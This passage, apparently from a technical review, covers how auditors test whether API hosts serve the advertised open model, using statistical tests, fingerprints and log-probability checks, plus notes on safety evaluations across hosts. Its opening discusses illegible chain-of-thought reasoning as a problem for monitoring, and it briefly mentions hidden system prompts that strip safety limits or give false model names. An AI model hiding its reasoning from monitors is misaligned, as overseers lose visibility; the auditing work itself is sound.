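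Jozdien still defends the finding that models make some use of illegible reasoning. Such text might help a model reach the right answer even if clear reasoning would help it more, and that would still be a problem for monitoring. In one of the paper's experiments, which generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions, there was little overall relationship between legibility and correctness. nostalgebraist agrees that illegible reasoning could be better than none, but suspects that Targon's nonsense did not help the model.

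Jozdien also thinks, with less confidence, that the results for QwQ, another open model, depend less on the host. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) partly supports this. A repeat of the R1 experiment on Novita again found no garbled reasoning. GPT-4o gave the original R1 answers nearly the same scores as before, so a change in the grader could not explain the difference in R1's results. QwQ's high illegibility scores, however, appeared again in a new run.

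But a high illegibility score did not always mean the text was nonsense. QwQ often switched to Chinese, and nearly all the passages that a second model translated made sense in context. GPT-4o also gave worse scores when QwQ's reasoning included hesitation or reversals, and other AI graders disagreed with its scores. These problems weaken the argument from the 53% drop in accuracy, because that experiment cut QwQ's reasoning where the grader had judged it illegible. The cut may have removed useful reasoning in Chinese, which would lower accuracy even if nonsense did not help the model.

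### Pinning and recording the host

A researcher who uses a router should pin the host by naming it in the request and turning off fallback to others. Otherwise the mix of hosts can change from day to day. If a baseline runs on Monday and a new safety method on Tuesday, an improvement may come from a better endpoint rather than the method. A larger sample does not fix this, because differences between hosts do not average out like random noise.

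The published results should then include the host, the dates, the precision label, the sampling and reasoning settings, and any system prompt. The complete replies are also worth saving, including the name of the host that answered and any error codes. The R1 rerun was possible because Jozdien's files showed that every request had gone to Targon.

Pinning the host would not have prevented the error, because the experiment already used a single host in practice. Researchers also need to check that the host serves the model properly. A sensible start is to run a short capability test on two or three hosts, then repeat the main safety experiment on a second host. A pinned host can still change its software without notice. When a result depends on rare outputs or on one exact checkpoint, running the published weights on rented hardware is safer.

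Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gets much of the reporting right. It names the endpoint for each model and excludes prompts that a service blocked before they reached the model, which happened three times with Kimi. Kimi K2.6 scored 93.8 out of 100 for safety on standard tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 78.9. But the study tested each model on only one endpoint. For Kimi and DeepSeek, this was the developer's own API, so customers of other hosts can't tell how far the scores apply to the models they use.

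### What a decisive study would measure

Direct evidence on open models is very limited. The DeepSeek V3 probe in the ICML paper compared endpoints, but only as an illustration. The R1 case involved two hosts and measured legibility and accuracy, not refusals. Kadadekar measured refusals, but on small models outside any commercial service. These studies establish that a safety result can fail to hold for another copy or host, but they don't estimate how many endpoints have this problem or how serious it usually is.

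A decisive study would compare many hosts of several widely used open models with a reference deployment of each model at native precision. It would send every endpoint the same harmful requests, along with harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a host could also make a model refuse too much. Truthfulness, bias and jailbreaks would need their own tests, in more than one language. Sending the requests to all endpoints during the same hours, and repeating the study over several weeks, would help separate differences between hosts from changes over time.

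Each prompt would also need several runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied the random seed and temperature for four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of the harmful prompts fell below its threshold for a stable decision, so a single run could make an honest host look different from the reference. Comparing repeated runs of the reference would show how much variation to expect.

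A study also needs enough prompts to detect differences in refusal rates. Suppose the reference refuses 90% of harmful requests and an endpoint refuses 85%. With one answer to each of 100 prompts, a study would usually miss this difference, because the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 680 prompts per endpoint, and more if it compared many hosts. Repeated runs of the same prompt reduce noise but can't fully replace a wider range of prompts.

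The study would have to count filter blocks, model refusals, safer alternatives and failed requests separately. People would also need to check a sample of the AI judge's labels. To find causes, the researchers could make one change to the reference at a time, such as quantizing it to FP4, adding a system prompt or using a faulty template, and see which change reproduces an endpoint's behaviour.

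Hosts' contracts could hinder safety research. Abraham and Bucknall report that Together AI's terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking". It is unclear whether the company would apply this to academic safety tests, so researchers might need its permission first.

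## Statistical tests of an endpoint against the reference weights

In a statistical test, the auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference deployment, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same output distribution. This uses more of each answer than benchmarks and tool-call checks do, since they only mark it right or wrong. The prompts don't need to have correct answers, so customers can use prompts from their own work.

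The test has to allow for the normal variation between answers to the same prompt. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint and the reference have the same output distribution. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a significance level chosen in advance, usually 5%. At that level, the test will wrongly reject an endpoint with exactly the reference distribution 5% of the time.

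### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed the test that later studies use as their baseline and that the auditors of GLM 5.2 applied. In the main experiments, the researchers used 25 prompts, each with a Wikipedia passage for the model to continue. They sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 and stopped each after 50 tokens, which gave them 250 answers from the endpoint and 250 from the reference weights.

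The test needs a kernel, which is a measure of how similar two answers are. The Hamming kernel counts the positions where both answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" match at three positions, so their similarity is 3. Answers to different prompts have a similarity of zero.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity within each side with the similarity between the two sides. In its squared form, it is:

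MMD² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(e, e′)] − 2 × E[k(r, e)]

Here r and r′ are two answers from the reference, e and e′ are two from the endpoint, k is the kernel, and E means the average over many such pairs. If the endpoint and the reference have the same distribution, an endpoint answer resembles a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other, and the result is close to zero.

The auditor can get a p-value with a permutation test. The software pools all 500 answers, splits them randomly into two groups of 250 and recalculates the discrepancy. It repeats this 1,000 times. If 12 of the splits give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.012.

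The Hamming kernel works well with few answers because two long answers often share some tokens even though they are almost never identical. But it compares each position separately. Suppose one model writes "red apple" half the time and "green pear" the other half, and another writes "red pear" half the time and "green apple" the other half. The two models never give the same answer, but each word is as common at each position in one model's answers as in the other's, so the squared discrepancy is zero.

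With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a statistical pattern that identifies the source of a text). Power depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Power against a 4-bit copy (NF4) | Power against an 8-bit copy (INT8) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
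| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% |

The test would detect an 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B only 6% of the time, which is about its false-alarm rate. Replacing one model with another was much easier to detect. Power was 100% for every pair of models except those within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine hosts. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions as honest, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. Eleven failed, including four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. All the endpoints from Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI. The results are now out of date because they describe old models and the hosts' software at that time.

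Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B endpoint was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers also varied less than the reference's. In the three samples the paper prints for one prompt, the endpoint gave the same publisher and year each time, while the reference's answers differed. A different model or a host that ignored the requested temperature could cause this.

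Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, note that a test of outputs alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from a hidden prompt, an added search tool or another change in the serving stack. In their experiments, even minor configuration changes sometimes led to a rejection when the model was the same.

### Why partial substitution is hard to detect

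A host could save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. A simplified example shows how this weakens the test. Suppose a model can answer only A or B, and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A substitute gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Two one-token answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so the average similarity is the probability of a match:

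- **Two reference answers:** 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58
- **Two substitute answers:** 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52
- **One of each:** 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

The squared discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02. Summing the squared differences in probability gives the same number, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

Suppose the host sends only a tenth of its requests to the substitute. The endpoint then answers A with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.69. Each probability differs from the reference by 0.01, so the squared discrepancy is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. Compared with substituting every request, the difference is 10 times smaller and the squared discrepancy is 100 times smaller.

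The number of answers the auditor needs rises by the same factor of 100. With n answers from each side, the standard error of the difference in the share of A is about √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n), or 0.65 ÷ √n. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving 2.8 × 0.65 ÷ √n = 0.1 gives about 330 answers from each side for a difference of 0.1, and the same calculation gives about 33,000 for a difference of 0.01. If a host substitutes another model on a share s of its requests, the auditor needs about 1/s² times as many answers as for full substitution.

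Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) measured this effect on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They mixed each model's answers with those from an INT8 copy and applied Model Equality Testing. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, power fell to about 5%, no better than chance. By the rule above, an auditor would need 25 times as many answers to detect this mixture as to detect full substitution with the same power. For smaller models, power was below 20% even when every answer came from the copy.

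Cai and colleagues also compared other ways to detect a quantized copy:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's writing | 49% to 52% accuracy on FP8 and INT8 copies, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | Models often named their family or developer, but gave the right size or precision less than 5% of the time |
| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 88.4% on school mathematics problems, and its FP8 copy scored 87.5% |
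| Compare answers word for word at temperature zero | Long answers from hosts never matched those of a local copy exactly, over 100 prompts |
| Compare log-probabilities | The most sensitive method, but many endpoints don't return them |

In earlier work, the same type of classifier had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, so a method that detects full replacement can still fail to detect quantization. A host can also deliberately defeat some of these methods, for example with a system prompt that tells the model to give a false name. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined host, and considered trusted hardware more promising (discussed in a later section).

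### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is harder for a host to recognise. It sends the endpoint ordinary prompts from real conversations, each only once. The endpoint only has to return text, but the auditor must run the reference model locally and have access to its probabilities. One audit takes 100 requests to the endpoint and 10,000 local answers, 100 for each prompt.

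The auditor scores each answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the reference model. At each position, the reference model's most probable token has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer made up entirely of rank-1 tokens scores zero, and one with many unlikely tokens scores higher.

Next, the auditor ranks the endpoint's answer by score among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt. If it scores higher than 62 of them and ties with none, its percentile is 0.62. If the endpoint serves the reference weights, every percentile between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If a quantized copy produces unlikely words more often, too many percentiles will be close to 1. The Cramér–von Mises test then converts the unevenness of the 100 percentiles into a p-value.

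The researchers varied the share of substituted requests from 0% to 100% and calculated the average power over that range. Each test had 100 requests to the endpoint:

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
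| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |

The rank-based test is somewhat better at detecting 4-bit copies, but neither test reliably detects 8-bit ones. Hidden system prompts meant to remove a model's safety limits were much easier to find, with an average power of 86% to 90% for the rank-based test. Partial substitution is still a problem for this test. Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of prompts it needs is inversely proportional to a squared distance, as in the example above.

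The two tests disagreed about one commercial endpoint, Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service. Model Equality Testing rejected equality in every trial, while the rank-based test rejected it in only 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. Model Equality Testing used a version of the Hamming kernel that compares text character by character, so the missing space shifted everything after it. When the researchers put the space back, that test's rejection rate fell to 21%. An auditor relying on the first result alone could have wrongly accused the host because of a formatting error.

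### Log-probability checks

Log-probabilities can greatly reduce the number of answers a test needs. In the example with A and B, an auditor who sees only text needs hundreds of answers to estimate that the probability of A is 0.7. An endpoint that returns log-probabilities gives that number in a single answer, as ln 0.7 = −0.36. Log-probabilities could also help reveal partial substitution. If a tenth of the requests went to the substitute, about a tenth of the replies would show −0.51 instead, and the auditor could see two separate groups of values. This works only if the difference between the models is larger than the normal variation in the reported values.

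Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the prompt "x" and request a single token. The endpoint returns log-probabilities for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. They collect ten replies from each of two periods, average each token's log-probability within each period, and then calculate the average gap between the periods across tokens. A permutation test gives the p-value.

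The log-probability method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small models, some changed by as little as a single step of further training. It scored an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed and unchanged models. At GPT-4.1 prices, running it every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

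However, the study compared each endpoint with its own past, so a host that had served the wrong weights from the start would pass. An auditor can instead compare the endpoint with a reference deployment, but Cai and colleagues found that log-probabilities changed somewhat with the inference software and the type of chip. The auditor would first have to measure how much log-probabilities vary between honest deployments.

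Access is the other limitation. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities when the researchers checked. A host can stop returning them, or return correct ones only when it suspects a test. It can also set a minimum output length. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which raises the cost of a method that needs only one.

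### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL*, a method published in October 2026 by TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. It needs only text from the endpoint, with one answer to each of 200 prompts. The auditor scores these answers with the claimed model's weights, but doesn't have to generate new reference answers for every prompt. One audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU.

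The software calculates each answer's surprisal, which is the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the claimed model assigns to the answer's tokens. It then subtracts the surprisal expected if the tokens had been sampled from that model, and divides by the standard deviation. For example, if an answer has a surprisal of 43 and the expected surprisal is 30, with a standard deviation of 4, the score is (43 − 30) ÷ 4 = 3.25.

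An honest host may use a different temperature, which moves all the scores up or down together. The software corrects for this by finding the temperature at which the 200 scores balance around zero. It then counts the scores above 3. If the scores are normally distributed, only about one honest answer in 740 will score above 3, but penalties on repeated words and other settings can produce more. The thresholds in the study therefore allowed between 5 and 8 such answers out of 200.

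This approach suits partial substitution because a few strange answers can be enough. If a host substitutes 10% of 200 requests, 20 answers come from the other model. Should half of them score above 3, the count would exceed even the highest threshold, although the average over all 200 answers might hardly change. The power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests was:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
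|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

Qwen3.6-27B is the hardest substitute to detect because it is the previous release of the claimed model. For long answers, the result depended completely on which host served the model. The hosts generated these answers with their own default settings, which may explain the difference. A dishonest host might be able to hide a substitute by choosing its settings carefully.

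The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest. Adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test had no power against 10% substitution when their thresholds were set to allow the same range of honest settings. This comparison comes from the company that developed API-TAIL, whose researchers simulated the substituted traffic by mixing real answers from the substitute with answers they generated from the claimed model.

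API-TAIL is not a good test for quantization. It flagged endpoints with FP4 weights in at most 1.3% of audits with short answers. An auditor who wants to enforce a promise about precision would need another method.

### Why a pass does not prove equality

A p-value above 5% means only that the auditor did not find a difference. With 50 answers from each side, a test would detect a difference between probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 only about 18% of the time, so a substituted model would usually pass. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to resellers of model access, warns that a pass does not certify faithful serving. A host that wanted a clean report could pay for a very small test.

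In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the endpoint differs from the reference by at least a stated margin, and the auditor declares them equivalent only if the data reject that hypothesis. A common way to run the test at the 5% level is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin.

Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points in the probability of A, and the auditor observes a difference of 1 point. The conclusion depends on the number of answers:

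| Answers from each side | 90% confidence interval (points) | Test for a difference | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.7 to 11.7 | No difference found | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | −2.4 to 4.4 | No difference found | Equivalent |
| 40,000 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Difference found | Equivalent |

The ordinary test gives the same result for 100 answers as for 1,000, although the smaller sample is compatible with a difference of more than 11 points. With 40,000 answers, it rejects an endpoint for a difference that the auditor had decided was too small to matter. This is a problem for any very sensitive test, because no two deployments are exactly alike.

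None of the four methods above is a formal equivalence test as published, but an auditor could build one on the MMD, which estimates a distance. For their distance estimates, Gao and colleagues used 100 answers per prompt instead of ten and repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data. The auditor could use such resamples to compute an upper confidence limit on the distance and compare it with the margin. The conclusion would apply only to the prompts in the test and to differences that the kernel can detect, so the two models that write about apples and pears would still count as equivalent.

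### Setting the margin from honest deployments

The margin should allow for the differences that honest hosts produce, many of which are described in the first section. For example, when Zhu and colleagues ran the same weights on two types of NVIDIA chip, the rank-based test rejected equality in 6% to 9% of trials and Model Equality Testing in 8% to 14%, though both should have rejected it in about 5%.

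An auditor can measure this variation by running the official weights in several documented ways, with different chips, inference engines and levels of traffic. Each run should use the same prompts and number of answers as the real audit. Suppose five of these runs have squared discrepancies from the reference of 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. The auditor could set the margin at the largest value, 0.004. An endpoint would pass if its whole confidence interval is below 0.004 and fail if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes 0.004, the auditor would need more data.

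Five deployments are probably too few. If a new honest deployment comes from the same population as those already measured, it has a 1 in 6 chance of being the most extreme of the six. More generally, the chance of exceeding the largest of k earlier values is 1/(k + 1), so the auditor would need 19 deployments to reduce it to 5%. The deployments should also vary as much as real hosts do, since 19 nearly identical ones would make the margin too narrow.

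API-TAIL uses a similar idea to set its threshold. It ran each claimed model in 16 to 19 configurations with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and precisions. For each configuration, it simulated 2,000 honest audits and found the count that only 5% of them exceeded. The threshold is the highest of these counts. Leaving out a common setting can cause false accusations. Removing the configurations with penalties raised the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint from 3.5% to 26.9%.

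But every configuration the auditor adds can make substitution harder to detect. Including a 4-bit version in the pool, for example, means deciding that customers should accept one. The auditor should publish the list of accepted configurations and fix the margin before testing any host, since otherwise the auditor could easily choose a margin that gives the desired result.

A margin based on honest deployments shows how much they normally differ from the reference, but not how large a difference would be harmful. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the MMD and differences in accuracy on a set of coding problems (R² = 0.39). Customers who mainly care about correct answers should set a separate margin for accuracy on their own task.

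### Testing many hosts, or one host many times

An auditor who tests 100 honest endpoints at the 5% level should expect five false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 100 endpoints, each p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 100 = 0.0005. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles is too coarse for this threshold, because its smallest p-value above zero is 0.001. The auditor would need at least several thousand shuffles.

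Running several tests on the same endpoint also requires a correction. Gao and colleagues used up to three sets of prompts per endpoint, so they divided their 1% significance level by three. Miao and colleagues instead combined the p-values from five short prompts into one, using a method that preserves a strong result even when only one prompt reveals the difference.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of making even one false accusation, but it can miss real differences when there are many hosts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false accusations among the flagged endpoints. Suppose an auditor tests 20 endpoints and the four lowest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, with the rest above 0.05. Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.0025 and flags one endpoint. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the lowest p-value with 0.0025,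 the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on, and flags three. Benjamini–Hochberg is a reasonable way to choose endpoints for closer study, but Bonferroni is safer for a public accusation.

Repeated monitoring creates the same problem. An hourly test at the 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms a year for a single honest endpoint. In the log-probability study, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. They reported a change only if the test statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. Even with this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details when the researchers asked, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

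Another option is to count only changes that last. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, using prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens were almost equally probable. They counted a change only if the difference from the original answers stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the changes. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B.

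## Fingerprints from short answers, and tests of resellers

A statistical test checks whether an endpoint serves exactly the model it advertises. If the endpoint fails, the auditor still doesn't know which model the host is running. A fingerprint, which is a pattern in a model's outputs that identifies the model, can help answer that. The auditor collects fingerprints from many known models and looks for the one closest to the endpoint's. The two methods can give different results for a 4-bit copy of Llama, which is not exactly the published model but may still have a fingerprint closer to Llama's than to any other model's.

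Fingerprints also work for closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, because an auditor can collect reference answers from the developer's own API.

Asking the model for its name is much simpler, but the answer is weak evidence because a system prompt can supply a false name, and models rarely know their own size or precision. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) left such questions out of their tests, partly because the answers were inconsistent across services.

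### One-word answers

When asked to choose at random, language models tend to favor particular answers, which differ from model to model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models 30 times to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53, while GPT-4o mostly varied between 42, 37 and 57.

The full fingerprint uses ten such questions, including requests for a random letter, a favorite color, a city and a coin flip. Bruckner asked each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 combinations, and repeated each combination 30 times at temperature 1 (15 times for expensive models). Bruckner turned reasoning off and used a system prompt that required a one-word answer. The answer frequencies for each combination form a distribution. An auditor stores these distributions from a trusted deployment,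 then collects answers to the same questions from the endpoint.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between two distributions P and Q:

JSD = H(M) − ½ × [H(P) + H(Q)]

M is the average of P and Q, and H is the entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out a distribution is. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Suppose the reference always answers 42, and the endpoint answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half. Their entropies are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. M has 42 at 75% and 47 at 25%, so its entropy is 0.81 and the distance is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

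The auditor averages this distance over all the combinations and accepts the endpoint if the average is below a threshold. Some distance is normal even if the models match, because the samples are small. When Bruckner split one model's answers into two halves, the median distance between the halves was 0.14, compared with 0.46 between different models.

A strict threshold rejects more honest endpoints, and a loose one accepts more substitutes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common:

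| Combinations used | Queries, at 15 per combination | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Each query needs only about one token of output. An audit with 240 queries uses around 16,000 input tokens and costs at most a few cents. Collecting the full set of answers from 165 models on OpenRouter cost an average of $0.21 per model.

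These error rates are probably optimistic. The comparisons without a substitution used two halves of the same collection, so both halves had the same mix of hosts. When the reference and the endpoint came from different hosts, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The test also used all the other models as substitutes, most of them from other developers. A host that wanted to save money would more likely choose a smaller or older relative of the advertised model, which is harder to detect.

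Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of hosts that served the same model. Ten pairs were farther apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. That threshold is fairly low, and exceeding it doesn't mean that a host substituted another model. GPT-4 on Azure, an official channel for OpenAI's models, was 0.39 away from GPT-4 on OpenAI's own API. The largest gap, 0.72, was between the Cloudflare and Parasail endpoints for Llama 3.2 3B and is worth investigating further.

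Fingerprints are less reliable for identifying an unfamiliar model. The closest fingerprint came from the right model family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was only 0.14 from an open-weight Qwen model, about the same distance as between two halves of one model's answers. However, further training can remove such a resemblance. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron models derives from Llama 3.3, but its fingerprint was closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's.

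The method also excludes models whose reasoning can't be turned off, such as OpenAI's o-series, because reasoning changes how a model reaches its answer.

### IRIS and diverted traffic

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which prompts the model for longer random strings, such as 16 zeros and ones or eight digits. A string contains more information than a single word, including how often each symbol appears, which symbols follow each other, and how long the runs are. IRIS converts each answer into 179 such measurements. A classifier trained on answers from the claimed model and likely substitutes then estimates the probability that the claimed model wrote the answer. If the probability is below a threshold, the answer counts as a "tell".

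The number of tells gives an estimate of how much traffic the host diverts to another model. Suppose 5% of the claimed model's answers are tells and 75% of the substitute's are. If 26% of the endpoint's answers are tells, then:

Diverted share = (0.26 − 0.05) ÷ (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.30

If the auditor has no samples from the substitute, the substitute's tell rate is unknown. Assuming that all of its answers are tells gives a lower bound, here (0.26 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.22.

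The auditor also uses these rates to set the number of queries before contacting the suspect endpoint. In the best case, the claimed model almost never produces a tell, so a single tell is enough to flag the endpoint. If the host diverts 10% of requests and 75% of the substitute's answers are tells, each query has a 7.5% chance of producing one. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs ln(20) ÷ 0.075, or about 40 queries. Halving the diverted share doubles this number, whereas it quadruples the number for a discrepancy test. But the auditor needs thousands of reference answers to confirm that the claimed model's tells are so rare. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested most widely allows for some tells from the claimed model, so halving the diverted share quadruples the number of queries it needs too.

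For that test, they mixed real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter and used 80 queries per audit:

| True diverted share | Chance of detection | Average estimate of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% (false alarms) | 3% |
| 5% | 11% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 67% | 20% |
| 30% | 85% | 30% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% |

For individual pairs of models, the estimates were typically off by about 4 percentage points. The table leaves out 54 of the 272 possible pairs because a preliminary check showed that the models were too hard to tell apart. Many of these pairs were closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, which are also plausible substitutes for each other.

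The query budget is better treated as a planning estimate than a guarantee. In a separate check, Zhang and colleagues set budgets meant to detect 30% diversion at least 90% of the time. The budgets averaged 112 queries, but only 18% of the pairs reached that target, and the average detection rate was 73%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to small calibration samples of about 33 answers per pair.

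### Quantized copies and ordinary text

Bruckner expects quantization to change a model's fingerprint but did not run a controlled test. Zhang and colleagues compared 16-bit and 4-bit copies of small Qwen3 models. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, they could not distinguish the copies by asking for one number between 1 and 100 after removing differences in answer length and format. Asking for strings of 16 zeros and ones worked better. Tells made up 35% of the 4-bit copy's answers for that model, 74% at 1.7 billion parameters and 100% at 4 billion. Two runs of the same 16-bit copy produced almost no tells.

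This suggests that quantization may be easier to detect in larger models, though the test covered only one model family, up to 4 billion parameters. Among commercial endpoints, IRIS perfectly separated a BF16 endpoint for Qwen3 235B from an FP8 one, but for DeepSeek V3.2 the AUC between FP4 and FP8 was only 0.67. In both cases the endpoints belonged to different hosts, so the software around the model could also have caused the difference.

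The researchers then compared hosts of three open models in pairs. IRIS found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs, including two hosts that both advertised Mistral Nemo at FP8. In the only pair it could not distinguish, one host served Llama 3.3 70B at BF16 and the other at FP16. Without a reference deployment, the researchers could not tell which endpoint in a pair was closer to the official model.

Ordinary text was far less revealing than random strings. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the text that Gao and colleagues had collected from nine hosts for Model Equality Testing. It identified the correct host for only 9% to 13% of answers, about the same as guessing (11%). The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of random strings, because picking one host out of nine is harder than telling two apart. A large set of ordinary answers can still reveal differences between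 hosts, as in Model Equality Testing.

### Token Arena's fidelity score

*Token Arena* measures how closely an endpoint matches the developer's own API, and doesn't try to identify an unknown model. It sends 1,024 fixed prompts at temperature zero and compares the probabilities of the output tokens. The fidelity score is:

F = 100 × (1 − D ÷ Z)

D is the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, and Z is a constant that sets the scale. A score of 92 therefore does not mean that 92% of the answers match. The benchmark assigns one of three flags:

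| Fidelity score | Flag |
|---|---|
| 99.5 or higher | Faithful |
| 95 to 99.5 | Drifted |
| Below 95 | Quantized or modified |

Among 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b, the 13 labeled BF16 scored an average of 99.7. The six labeled FP8, "Turbo" or similar averaged 92.1, and their average accuracy was 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on AIME 2025.

*Token Arena* presents this as detection of undisclosed quantization, but these six hosts had disclosed it in their product names. The result shows that the score can separate the two groups, which is useful, but it isn't a case of catching undisclosed quantization. The reference is also questionable. OpenAI doesn't sell gpt-oss-120b through its own API, so the benchmark used Cerebras' BF16 endpoint, although the model's native precision is MXFP4. The best AIME score was 51%, close to what OpenAI measured at the low reasoning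 level, so the accuracy gaps may differ at the settings most customers would choose for hard problems.

The score needs token probabilities, which most endpoints on OpenRouter don't return, so a customer could not easily repeat the calculation.

### Mismatches at resellers and gateways

The worst results come from services that resell access to other companies' models, mainly closed ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* found 17 such resellers in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them, and four have since shut down. The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers between September and December 2025.

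They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 46%, matched a different model from the one advertised:

| Advertised model | Closest match | Resellers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
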